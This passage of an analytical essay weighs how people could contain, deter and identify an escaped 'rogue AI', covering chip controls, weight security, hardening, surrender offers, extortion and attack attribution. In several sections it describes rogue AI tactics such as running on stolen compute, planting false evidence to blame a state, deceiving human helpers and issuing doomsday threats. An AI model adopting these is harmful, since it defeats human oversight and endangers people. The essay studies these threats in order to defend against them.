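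"Superintelligence Strategy," by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes these features to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, and does not claim they would provide perfect security. Disabling smuggled chips does little about a rogue AI that runs on stolen computing time. The limits on connections might help more. If hijacked chips in different places could not work together, or if chips licensed for running models could not train them, the AI could survive on stolen machines but would find it hard to build a better version of itself.

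The other thing to guard is a model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends protecting them well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, but considers protection against a superpower implausible because it would take years and drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. It also warns that publishing the weights of a dangerous model cannot be undone.

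An escaped AI that runs its own copies has, in effect, taken its weights with it. Weight security can therefore help prevent a rogue AI from escaping, but it doesn't help against one that already has. It also doesn't help the incumbents once someone publishes the weights of a sufficiently capable model.

### How long a compute chokepoint lasts

The case for controlling chips rests on the close connection between computing power and AI capability. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to develop a model and its benchmark scores. But the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, which stays about the same.

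*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

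Suppose a dangerous capability costs $100 million a year to run when it first appears, and chip controls prevent a rogue AI from using more than $1 million worth of computing a year. The gap is 100-fold. If prices fall by a factor of *r* each year, the gap closes after

log(gap) / log(*r*)

years. At 13-fold a year, that is 1.8 years.

But the pace varies. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate of 3.2-fold a year for one set of competition mathematics problems.

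| Gap at the start | Years until it closes at 13-fold a year | At 4.7-fold a year | At 3.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 100-fold | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.7 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| 10,000-fold | 3.6 | 6.0 | 7.9 |

Making the controls ten times stricter adds about 11 months at the fastest of these rates and two years at the slowest. Controls that rely on scarce computing are therefore temporary under any of these estimates, though eight years would be enough time to install many air filters.

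*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) bases the 13-fold figure on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and planning a long campaign against the incumbents may not get cheaper at the same rate. Part of the fall in price may come from companies lowering their profit margins, which would not help an AI that has a fixed number of stolen chips. The figures also cover the cost of running models but not of training them. That is the right measure for an AI that already has its weights, but chip controls might remain effective for much longer at preventing it from training a successor.

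More direct evidence also suggests that controls on running AI would not last. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. If that continues, and someone publishes a model with a capability that only the largest data centers can run today, it will run within a year on home computers, which are too numerous for inspectors to track.

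Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models are less of a threat than they appear because frontier models are also getting cheaper to run. If both sides can do 13 times as much with their chips, a 99 to 1 lead is still 99 to 1. That is reassuring where an attacker has to outperform the defenders, as in breaking into a network that aligned AIs are watching. It is less reassuring for pathogen design, where a certain level of knowledge may be enough no matter how much more the defenders know. So when chip controls stop working, the loss matters most in biology, where defenders have to rely more on DNA screening.

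### Armor for the sheep

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin writes that defensive technology should do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves." He worries that a powerful AI could turn centralized defenses against their owners, and that concern applies to the chip controls described above. A system that can switch off any unauthorized chip can also switch off the incumbents' chips, so an AI that captured it might remove most of their 99 to 1 lead in one step. The risk is smaller when the most capable AIs guard the system, but building it would still give the incumbents a vulnerability they didn't have before.

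Guarding chokepoints also requires a guard whom everyone accepts. Buterin thinks universal surveillance is unworkable unless one power dominates the world, because each country's attempt to protect itself this way would frighten the others. He would rather not have such a power, since nobody could resist it if its AI turned out to be misaligned. Hardening carries less of this risk, because a filter works against a pathogen whether it comes from nature, a terrorist, a rogue AI or an incumbent that goes wrong, whereas chip controls offer little protection against the people and AIs who run them.

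Buterin still supports some use of chokepoints. He favors slowing the most dangerous AI development, probably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, to give civilization longer to prepare. He adds that much of the secure hardware needed for defense would also help countries check that others were keeping to the treaty.

*Defensive acceleration* is the plan to make the world safer by speeding up protective technology. A 2026 critique argues against a version it calls "naive defensive acceleration", which relies mostly on inventing better defenses. Before the First World War, a "cult of the offensive" led governments to expect quick victories. The critique describes a similar "cult of the defensive" among people who now expect technology to make attacks with AI or biology too difficult to attempt. In its view, they pay too little attention to the institutions that investigate threats,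 maintain alliances and stop attackers.

Part of the argument is that better defenses don't always make defense the better choice. Imagine a country that must spend three times as much to invade its neighbor as the neighbor spends on defense, and six times as much to defend itself as the neighbor spends on attack. Both ratios are unfavorable, but the one for defense is twice as high, so the country has a reason to strike first. Walls that lower the defense ratio from six to five would not change that, because it has to fall below three.

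The incumbents' equivalent of striking first is to find the rogue AI and shut it down, which may take far fewer resources than hardening. But they might not find it in time, and hardening does not depend on finding it. The critique's other main objection is that one country's defenses may alarm its rivals or redirect an attack. This is a serious problem for missile shields but much less so for clean air and reliable software, which threaten nobody. The critique also accepts that careful work on defenses is promising in biology.

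### Defenders who have to obey the law

Aligned AIs have to respect legal limits that a rogue AI can ignore. These limits restrict hardening less than any other defense, because most hardening takes place on the defender's own property. A hospital, for example, can filter its air without asking anyone's permission.

Guarding chokepoints requires authority over other people's businesses, so a government usually has to act first. After that, the rogue AI's freedom to break the law is of limited help, because the rules apply to suppliers, who have licenses and customers to lose. The AI could still turn to criminals or dishonest middlemen.

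The law is the greatest obstacle when defenders go after the rogue AI itself. An army can act abroad but usually not against its own citizens or their AIs. An intelligence service can act in secret, but another country that discovered the operation might treat it as an act of war. If an AI's owner wants it to take over and it has not yet broken any law, perhaps no one has the legal right to stop it. Governments could give defensive AIs wider powers in advance, but those powers would themselves be dangerous, and voters who had not seen the threat might reject them.

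### What each strategy asks of liberty

Interdiction intrudes on few people when there are few gateways. DNA screening requires some scientists to prove their identity and lets companies keep records of those scientists' purchases. Chip controls mean cameras and inspections in data centers, which most people never visit. Interdiction becomes more intrusive as gateways multiply. If dangerous models can run on a home computer, a government that insists on interdiction has to monitor home computers, and its program begins to resemble Bostrom's surveillance proposal.

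Hardening usually doesn't intrude on people's privacy, but it may still involve compulsion. Landlords would have to meet new air standards, and taxpayers would have to pay much of the cost. Automatic updates let a software company change a person's computer at any time. Constant testing for infection is the most sensitive part of Buterin's plan, because a device that detects an infection and alerts the wearer could also report it to their employer or the police. Engineers could design it to alert only the wearer, but then the incumbents would have to trust infected people to stay home.

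### Which strategy suits which domain

Defending against pathogens requires both guarding chokepoints and hardening targets. Screening DNA orders is cheap because there are few suppliers, and clean air and protective equipment still protect people when screening fails. Mirror bacteria are an exception, because preventing anyone from making them may be the only reliable protection.

Software has no comparable chokepoint once a capable model has escaped or someone has published its weights, because anyone can copy an exploit. The incumbents should defend software with automatic updates and verified code, and guard their own models' weights closely. For protecting infrastructure, spare parts and alternative supply routes look like a better investment than export controls, since sanctions have not kept ordinary electronics away from drone makers.

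### Buying time

Interdiction is cheaper and can start sooner, so it might hold off attackers while the incumbents harden everything else. Suppose again that a rogue AI tries once a month to make a pathogen, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. If installing air-cleaning equipment takes five years, the AI has a 45% chance of succeeding before the work is finished. If screening DNA orders stops 72% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, that chance falls to 15%. This is lower than the 21% chance it would have if installation took only two years and nobody screened orders.

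The benefit depends on the rogue AI not finding a way around the screening. If it finds one after a year, its chance of success over the five years goes back up to 40%. The incumbents should therefore keep testing their chokepoints and plan as though each might fail without warning.

Interdiction can also be slow. President Trump ordered a new DNA screening policy in May 2025 and gave officials 90 days to write it. They finished 15 months late, and the policy will not be in full force until October 2027. NTI points out that a later administration could revise it, and that the agency responsible for testing the screeners can do so only if it is funded.

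The timing of the rogue AI's arrival also matters. Chip controls are most effective when a dangerous capability first appears, and they weaken as that capability gets cheaper. Hardening protects almost nothing at first and improves with each building and computer secured. Chip controls would probably no longer keep much from a rogue AI that appears ten years after the incumbents have established themselves, but it could also face a world with clean air and secure software, depending on what the incumbents do with those ten years. Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. A government that has just paid for a cheap protection may find it easier to postpone an expensive one.

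## Deterrence and extortion when the attacker has no territory

If the incumbents cannot block every cheap attack in time, they might still deter a late rogue AI from trying one. Premise 3 of the bypass argument assumes they can't. This is plausible because governments usually deter one another by threatening cities, armies and industries, and a rogue AI has none of these.

### Punishment and denial

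A defender can deter an attack by threatening to retaliate (*deterrence by punishment*) or by making the attack unlikely to work (*deterrence by denial*). The political scientist Glenn Snyder developed this distinction in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Yamashita explains in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* that both forms act on an attacker's intentions, whereas defense reduces its ability to do harm. An air filter, for example, is only a defense if the attacker doesn't know about it. To deter a rogue AI, the incumbents would have to advertise some of their filters, which would also show the AI which attacks to avoid.

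Yamashita gives a formula by the political scientist Alexander George for when an aggressor will hold back:

*p*(*C* + *R*) > (1 − *p*)*B*

Here *p* is the chance of retaliation, *C* is the aggressor's cost, *R* is the damage it expects to suffer, and *B* is what it would gain. An aggressor that could gain 100 and lose 100 holds back if retaliation is more than 50% likely. If it could lose only 1, retaliation has to be more than 99% likely.

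During the Cold War, the weakness of threatened punishment was *p*, because a government might not dare to launch nuclear missiles at an enemy that could fire back. The incumbents would have less reason to hesitate against a rogue AI with few resources, which would usually be much less able to hit back. Their problem is *R*, because the AI may have almost nothing to lose.

Deterrence requires a promise as well as a threat. The attacker has to believe that the defender will carry out the threat if it attacks and will spare it if it doesn't. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2005) compares deterrence to a bargain in which the defender offers something better than a fight. The attacker must understand the threat and weigh costs against benefits. For punishment to work, the defender must be able to reach something the attacker values more than what it expects to gain.

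The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that "One more step and I shoot" can deter someone only if it implies "And if you stop I won't." The incumbents would find this promise hard to make, because they would want to delete a rogue AI whether or not it attacked anyone. As Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the prospect of certain death may stun a person, but it leaves them no choice to make.

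### How states have deterred terrorists

Terrorists often have no territory either, but Trager and Zagorcheva argue that threats can still deter them, because terrorist groups usually rank their goals and choose strategies that serve those goals. A state can therefore threaten a group's political goals even when it can't find the members. The two are replying to three common objections: that terrorists are irrational, that they are willing to die, and that they have no "return address" to retaliate against.

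The main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a rebel group in the southern Philippines. The Philippine and US governments accommodated some of the group's political aims, and could withdraw this accommodation if the group worked with al-Qaeda. This kind of deterrence only works when a group wants something that a government can grant.

People disagree about whether to call such methods deterrence. *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism* (Davis and Jenkins, 2002) describes the concept as too limiting and naive for the war on terrorism. But it recommends putting at risk what terrorists hold dear, and threatening force against any state or group that helps them get weapons of mass destruction.

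Some historical evidence suggests that threats can work. *Deterrence and Coercion of Non-State Actors* (Payne, Bar and colleagues, 2008) examines ten conflicts, with opponents ranging from the Barbary pirates to Aum Shinrikyo and Hezbollah. In some of them, a group that could still have attacked chose not to, at least for a while. States achieved this by trial and error, using different mixtures of punishment, denial and inducements, and no single method worked everywhere. The states usually wanted to destroy the group and seldom set out to deter it, and attacks sometimes resumed when circumstances changed. Temporary deterrence is useful against a group that plants bombs, but much less reassuring against an AI that might need only one successful attack.

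*Fencing in Warfare* argues that a state trying to destroy a group can still deter the group's associates, or deter particular acts during the fighting. This is a reply to critics who say the state cannot deter the group itself, because the group gains nothing by behaving well. Similarly, the incumbents could promise, while hunting a rogue AI, to store its copies if they catch it and to delete them only if it has released a pathogen. The AI would then have a reason to avoid the worst attack even after it had started fighting.

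The AI's associates are easier to threaten than the AI is, since a laboratory technician, for example, has a home and can go to prison. Trager and Zagorcheva think that a terrorist group's supporters are often less committed than its core members, and easiest to deter early in the long preparations for a major attack. Governments could also put pressure on whoever shelters the AI, an approach that Sin (2024) lists as "triadic deterrence" among the models in the terrorism literature. Payne and colleagues describe a case in which Israel pressed Lebanon's government to restrain Hezbollah. The AI's equivalent of a host government might be a data center operator that doesn't check its customers. However, the threat of prison deters only helpers who know what they are helping with, and a rogue AI could lie to them.

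### What a rogue AI could lose

A rogue AI might value its copies, its computing power or its goals.

An AI with a thousand copies loses little when the incumbents delete one, so threatening a copy is weaker than threatening a person's life. The AI might value its copies only for the work they do. The incumbents might have more success with a copy they already hold, such as the one its developer kept. They could promise to preserve that copy, and perhaps run it again one day, provided the escaped copies attack nobody. The copy would be a kind of hostage, and the incumbents would not have to find the escaped AI first.

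Threatening to seize a rogue AI's stolen computing power is a weak deterrent because the incumbents would take it back anyway. To bargain with it, the incumbents would have to let the AI keep some, for example by allowing it a fixed number of chips in a data center they can inspect. People whose computers the AI had stolen might reasonably object to this.

Bargaining over the AI's goals is the closest parallel to the Philippine case. If the AI wants paperclips, the incumbents could promise to make a great many if it gives itself up and none if it attacks. This would take few resources and could matter to the AI even if it expects to be gone before the paperclips are made. But some goals are unsafe to bargain over. If an AI cared about particular people, threatening its goals would mean threatening those people, which aligned systems should refuse to do. And if it wanted above all to kill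 everyone, the incumbents would have nothing to offer it. Trager and Zagorcheva agree with Schelling that coercion is impossible between opponents whose interests are exactly opposed.

### An AI that expects deletion

Suppose a rogue AI values success at 100 and deletion at 0. If the incumbents will delete it whatever it does, holding back is worth 0 and an attempt with a 1% chance of success is worth 1, so the AI should try. The threat of deletion doesn't deter it, because it already expects to be deleted. Better defenses don't change the choice either, because an attempt with a 0.01% chance of success is still worth 0.01.

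Now suppose the incumbents offer to let the AI keep running under supervision if it surrenders, and the AI values this at 10. It doubts they will keep their word, so it multiplies the 10 by the probability that they will.

| Chance that an attack succeeds | Value of attacking | How likely the AI must think it is that the incumbents will keep their promise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | Over 1% |
| 1% | 1 | Over 10% |
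| 5% | 5 | Over 50% |
| 20% | 20 | No level of trust is enough |

Denial therefore becomes useful once the incumbents make the AI an offer, because better defenses reduce how much they need to offer and how much the AI needs to trust them.

In general, let *W* be the value of winning, *F* the value of trying and failing, and *H* the value of holding back. The AI gains by attacking if its chance of success is greater than

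(*H* − *F*) / (*W* − *F*)

Punishment lowers *F*, the value of failure to the AI. If the incumbents could lower it to −50 by ruining goals the AI cares about, an AI that expected deletion would attack only if its chance of success was above 33% (50 divided by 150). Punishment can therefore deter even an AI that expects deletion, as long as some outcome is worse for it than deletion.

Buterin argues in *My response to AI 2027* that a high chance of even partial failure would strongly deter an AI "that already occupies a powerful position in the world". By the formula, if such an AI already has 80 of the 100 it wants and would lose everything by failing, it needs more than an 80% chance of success. A late rogue AI that has only 1 needs just over 1%. The argument therefore works well against the dominant AI in the scenario Buterin was answering, but offers little protection against a newcomer.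 The incumbents' head start makes deterrence harder in this respect, because it leaves the newcomer with so little to lose.

Real AIs may not calculate this way. An AI that expected later AIs to share its goals might hold back to avoid spoiling their chances, and an AI trained to finish tasks might not care about being deleted.

### Making the offer believable

A rogue AI would have reason to doubt a promise to spare it, because the incumbents could delete it after it surrendered and lose nothing. *Credible Commitments* describes three ways to make commitments believable: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing future payoffs, and manipulating risk. To reduce their freedom, the incumbents could pass a law protecting AIs that surrender and give an independent custodian a copy of each one. Future payoffs would matter if more rogue AIs were likely to appear, since each would want to know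 what had happened to the others. If the incumbents broke one promise, later AIs would have less reason to surrender.

The incumbents would have to trust the AI too, because it might surrender most of its copies and hide one. The incumbents could make the deal depend on good behavior for years afterward, but the threat of losing the deal might not deter a hidden copy that was planning a decisive attack.

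Generous surrender terms could also encourage escapes. If surrendering is worth 10 to an AI and staying with its developer is worth only 5, the AI has a reason to escape and then surrender. To avoid this, the incumbents could make staying worth 20, surrendering worth 10, and getting caught worth 0.

### Economic rights for AIs

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose a broader bargain, in which AIs would have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as companies already can. They argue that humans and misaligned AIs would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, with each side doing best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other. They think a bare right not to be needlessly harmed would do little, because it wouldn't create gains from trade.

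Suppose each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If trade adds 2 to each side's share when both keep the peace, a side that expects peace does better by keeping it, since 5 is more than 4. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since 1 is more than 0. Trade therefore makes peace possible, but each side still needs some reason to expect it from the other.

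Salib and Goldstein argue that a very capable AI might trade with humans because of comparative advantage. They imagine an AI that is better than people at everything and whose goal is to find prime numbers, but which is short of chips. If it used a chip to control a robot that maintains its servers, it couldn't use that chip to find primes. It may do better to have people maintain the servers in exchange for, perhaps, a vaccine that is easy for it to design and valuable to them.

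This advantage might not last. If anyone can quickly make another specialized AI that costs less to run than a person costs to feed, people may have nothing left to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that the gains from trade could run out, but expect them to last longer than most people assume. How long they last depends on which resource the AIs are short of and whether people need it too.

A more serious objection is that an AI might respect property only until it was strong enough to take everything, and use the years of peace to prepare. A cap on AI wealth, or a rule that new copies get no rights of their own, would slow its preparation.

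Salib and Goldstein were not writing about a rogue AI that arrives late, and such an AI would have little to trade. The incumbents already have aligned AIs to design vaccines, so the most valuable thing it could offer might be a promise not to attack. Economic rights would probably do more good earlier, while a misaligned AI was still deciding whether to escape, because savings and a legal way to earn more would give it something to lose. But the AI could also spend those savings on an attack, and if it had legally earned $10 million, it would not have to steal that money first.

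### Threats in place of attacks

A rogue AI can make threats, like the 1% minority in Christiano's example, which threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The AI would have to convince the incumbents that it could carry out the threat, that it would, and that it would stop if they met its demand.

A rogue AI that threatens to use a doomsday weapon would have to prove that it has one. Kydd and Walter argue that terrorists cannot change minds with "cheap talk", because their targets know that they have reason to exaggerate. Anyone can claim to have such a weapon, and incumbents who gave in without proof would soon face many hoaxes. A small demonstration would be more convincing, but it would help the incumbents prepare a defense and might lead them to the AI.

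Even if the AI has the weapon, using it may make no sense, because an AI that wants lasting control would be destroying what it was bargaining for. Zagare (2023) criticizes classical deterrence theory for a similar inconsistency, since it treats countries as rational when others threaten them and irrational when they carry out their own threats. A rogue AI could try to make its threat believable by automating its response, but the incumbents would need evidence that the mechanism existed and that the AI couldn't switch it off. An AI that expected deletion would have less to lose by carrying out its threat, which would make the threat more believable.

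Whether a threat works also depends on what the AI demands. Schelling recalls an explosives maker in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who carries nitroglycerin so that the London police won't dare arrest him. He is safe because they believe he would use it, but he only wants them to leave him alone. Schelling calls a threat meant to make someone act "compellence" and thinks it is usually harder than deterrence. If a person holding a large bomb threatens to throw it unless someone moves, that someone may not believe the threat until the bomb goes off, when it is too late to comply.

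Demanding half the world is an extreme case of compellence. The transfer would take years, and the AI would have to maintain its threat and stay hidden throughout. The incumbents would also have no assurance that it would stop there. Handing over half would turn their 99 to 1 lead into an even contest, and the AI could then make the same threat with far more resources.

A demand to be left alone is more plausible. But if the incumbents are already searching for the AI, the AI has to make them stop, which Schelling says has some of the difficulties of compellence. If they aren't searching yet, they learn from the threat that there is something to look for.

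### Whether to refuse

Suppose the incumbents have 99 units and believe that, if they refuse the AI's demand, it will destroy everything with probability *q*. If they refuse, they lose 99*q* units on average. If they agree to an even split, they give up 49. Complying therefore loses them less only if *q* is above about 49%, even if they are sure the AI will never ask again. Modest demands are much harder to refuse. If the AI demands just one unit, they lose less by complying whenever *q* is above about 1%.

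The argument for refusing small demands is that giving in encourages more of them. If the incumbents gave up 1% of what they had left each time, they would lose half of what they started with after giving in 69 times. Suppose *q* is 5%. The incumbents then lose about 5 units on average each time they refuse and about 1 each time they give in, so refusing is better only if it prevents more than four fifths of the threats. It is uncertain whether it would, and with a threat this large, the incumbents could not recover from one mistake.

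Research on terrorism offers some encouragement. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, Abrahms (2006) argues that attacking civilians is not an effective way to win political concessions, and notes that researchers had largely neglected the outcomes of such campaigns. Kydd and Walter, however, think terrorists sometimes do persuade their audiences to do what the terrorists want. Neither article is about a group that could plausibly threaten the whole world.

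The record on ransom payments is less encouraging. Most victims of data extortion refused to pay in 2025, but criminals could still expect an average of about $43,000 per victim, assuming those who paid gave that year's median amount. Refusing to pay works only if nearly everyone does it, but the incumbents are thousands of separate owners, and a frightened company might pay in secret.

The incumbents could make refusal more believable by making it hard for themselves to give in. Schelling notes that a threat of damage doesn't work on an unmanned vehicle, because there is no driver to frighten. If the systems that control money and chips could not transfer them under threat, and the AI knew this, it would have less to gain by threatening anyone. But the incumbents would be stuck with this rule if the AI went ahead anyway. They would be safer if they also had clean air and stocks of respirators,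 which would make a threatened pandemic less frightening and refusal less dangerous.

Refusing extortion is mostly compatible with offering survival to AIs that surrender, if the incumbents publish the offer in advance and never improve it in response to a threat. The offer still gives a dangerous AI something it wants, but an AI with a pathogen would get no better terms than an AI without one. It would therefore have no reason to make a pathogen to bargain with, though it might still want one to use in an attack.

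## Finding out who attacked, and responding

Threats of punishment deter an attacker only if it expects the incumbents to identify it. *Attribution* means establishing who carried out an attack, with enough confidence to act on it. Governments sometimes suspect the wrong party at first. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, officials suspected Iraq of breaking into US military computers. Within weeks, before anyone had retaliated, the FBI traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and one in Israel. A late rogue AI would probably be harder to find, and it might try to shift the blame to a government.

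### How investigators trace an attack

Investigators of a cyberattack start with the techniques and malicious software used, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025). They then look for the servers that controlled the software, ask who had a reason to choose that victim, and compare their findings with secret intelligence and reports from security companies. US agencies may then state how confident they are about who was responsible. High confidence means beyond reasonable doubt, with no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing but other explanations are possible. Low confidence means that the evidence points to someone but has significant gaps.

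Skilled attackers erase records and use new methods and servers each time, but they can't be sure that this will hide them. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) argues that they can be deterred only because of this uncertainty.

When people fall ill, investigators first have to work out whether the cause was an attack. In 1984, members of a religious cult in Oregon deliberately gave 751 people food poisoning. Health officials blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers, and the attack came to light a year later, when the cult's leader accused his own aides.

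If the organism is engineered, its DNA may contain clues to its designer, because laboratories use different genetic parts and combine them in different ways. In a 2020 competition, the best program identified the laboratory behind an engineered DNA sequence about 80% of the time. But it had been trained on earlier work from the laboratories it was choosing among, and investigators would have no earlier work from a rogue AI. They would have to rely more on ordinary evidence, such as equipment purchases, DNA orders and the testimony of helpers.

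Finding out who carried out an attack can take years. After anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001, the FBI spent much of its time investigating the wrong man, and the government later paid him a $5.8 million settlement. In 2008 the FBI named a scientist at an Army laboratory as the attacker, shortly after he had killed himself.

| Case | Time until officials named a culprit | How firm the answer was |
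|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures hack, 2014 | 25 days | The FBI blamed North Korea, though some outside experts doubted it |
| WannaCry, 2017 | 7 months | Britain called North Korean hackers "highly likely" |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Under 8 months | Britain called Russia's military "almost certainly" responsible |
| Winter Olympics hack, 2018 | 32 months | The US charged Russian officers, after false clues had pointed to North Korea |
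| Oregon food poisoning, 1984 | 1 year | Two cult members went to prison |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Nearly 7 years | An expert panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from |

The origin of an outbreak can remain uncertain for years. US intelligence agencies agreed that the COVID-19 virus was not a weapon, but five years after the first cases they still disagreed about whether it came from a laboratory, and most had low confidence in their answers.

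The table measures how long governments took to publicly name an attacker. They may have known who it was sooner. Data from EuRepoC, a European database of cyber incidents, show that attribution has become faster on average, and that official announcements take longer than unofficial ones. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) examined 164 cases in which the United States, Germany, Australia or Japan publicly blamed another state. The governments stated how confident they were in only a few of these cases.

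### When the attacker is an AI

Each step of identifying the attacker is harder when it is an AI running on stolen computers. Investigators who trace the attack first reach the computers' owners, who are also victims and may live in dozens of countries. A new AI has no record of past attacks to compare with this one. Asking who stood to gain may mislead investigators if nobody understands the AI's goals.

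The usual categories of responsibility don't fit well either. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates three questions about a cyber operation by an AI: whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded it. Answering one doesn't settle the others. The framework assumes that a state is behind the operation. With a rogue AI, investigators might learn which company trained the model, but nobody deployed it for the attack or commanded it. A frightened government that learns an American model carried out the attack could easily take it as an attack by the United States.

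*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the evidence is often split between two parties. The victim sees what an AI agent does but not whose account it runs on, while the company hosting the model sees the account but not the harm. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described its attackers as AI agents running on an unknown model. OpenAI took another four days to realize the agents were its own, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

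Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent through AI companies' logs. An investigator puts a "canary", such as an unusual reference code, into something the agent will read, then asks the companies to search their logs for it. If the agent's owner might filter out odd codes, the canary can be something the agent needs for its task, such as a web page's particular combination of subject and style. The method worked well in their tests, but it only covers models that a company hosts, so a late rogue AI running its own copies would leave nothing in those logs. A search that found nothing would still rule out many suspects.

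An AI that wants a state to take the blame can plant evidence as well as hide. Suppose investigators think a certain state is four times as likely to be guilty as a rogue AI, and there are no other suspects. They then find code that only this state has used before. If the state is guilty, there is a 50% chance it would have left such a clue. How much the clue should change the investigators' estimate depends on how often a rogue AI would plant it.

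| Chance that a rogue AI would plant the clue | Chance that the state is guilty, given the clue |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 69% |

In the second row, the clue isn't evidence either way. In the third, it counts slightly in the state's favor, because a guilty state would have been more careful. Investigators should therefore give more weight to evidence that is hard to forge, such as intercepted orders from the state's own commanders. Even confessions could mislead them, because people recruited by an AI posing as a government would honestly testify that they had worked for that government.

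Investigators also have some advantages against an AI. Its copies probably share habits, which would help connect one attack to another. If the original developer still has a copy, researchers can compare its behavior with the attacker's. Aligned AIs can do much of the investigation. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 of its attackers' actions in hours, which would normally have taken days.

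### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that tested what officials might do before they know who attacked them. RAND ran the exercise four times, starting in spring 2025. Each time, 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the senior members of the US National Security Council, who had to recommend a response to the president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organizations. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like that of 2025.

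In the first round, a massive cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, a week later, participants learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled. They had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents didn't communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

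In all four runs, participants' choices depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspect | Favored response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Welcome partner |
| Rogue AI | Quickly lock down networks to stop the AI from spreading | Necessary partner |

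The United States could hardly mobilize against China and work closely with it at the same time. If a rogue AI was responsible and the United States blamed China, it would waste effort and also alienate the country whose help it needed most.

Participants looked for steps that made sense no matter who had attacked. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive responses. That makes a mistake more likely, because they would feel the most pressure to act while they still had little evidence of who was responsible.

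Once the groups knew the attacker was an AI, they all wanted to strike back, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had already spread so far. They wanted better ways to trace AI agents and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They also wanted a private channel to China, set up in advance, for discussing a rogue AI. In the two runs where participants discussed the public's role, they disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, since people might wreck equipment the country needed.

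The exercise is good evidence that attribution would shape the response, because the same pattern appeared in all four groups. It is weaker evidence about how a real crisis would end. Nobody played the Chinese government, and the organizers revealed the culprit after a week, much faster than governments named the attacker in any of the real cases above. The scenario also had no established majority of aligned AIs to help investigate or fight back.

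### A war between incumbents

The worst damage from a cheap attack might therefore come from the incumbents' response. Suppose an attack costs $10 million and has a 1% chance of starting a war that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage from the war alone is $100 billion, or $10,000 for every dollar the AI spent. The incumbents' 99 to 1 lead wouldn't prevent this damage, since they would be using most of their resources to fight one another. The attack could start the war even if it failed in every other respect, as long as it looked like the work of a rival state.

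How sure a government should be before it retaliates depends on how bad a mistake would be. If it is 80% sure that a state is guilty, retaliating makes sense only if attacking an innocent state would be less than four times as bad as leaving a guilty one unpunished. If it is 99.5% sure, retaliating makes sense even if the mistake would be almost 200 times as bad. A rogue AI that reduces a government's confidence from 99.5% to 80% therefore gives a cautious government good reason to wait. The danger is that a government won't realize its confidence should have fallen and will retaliate anyway.

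The United States responded to the Sony, WannaCry and NotPetya attacks with public accusations, sanctions and criminal charges rather than war, which is somewhat reassuring. But none of these was a sudden attack that killed people in an American city, like the one in RAND's exercise, which killed 26. False evidence about who attacked seems most dangerous after an attack that kills many people, or when two states already expect to fight.

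UNIDIR (2023), a United Nations research institute, recommends that countries cooperate on investigations and say how confident they are in their conclusions. The cooperation is partly meant to keep a mistaken accusation from escalating into a conflict. Both measures would also help against a rogue AI. For example, two rival states that had each suffered similar attacks could compare evidence and discover that they had a common enemy. They would need to agree beforehand on how to do this, because an offer to share evidence during a crisis might look like a trick.

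### Three last resorts

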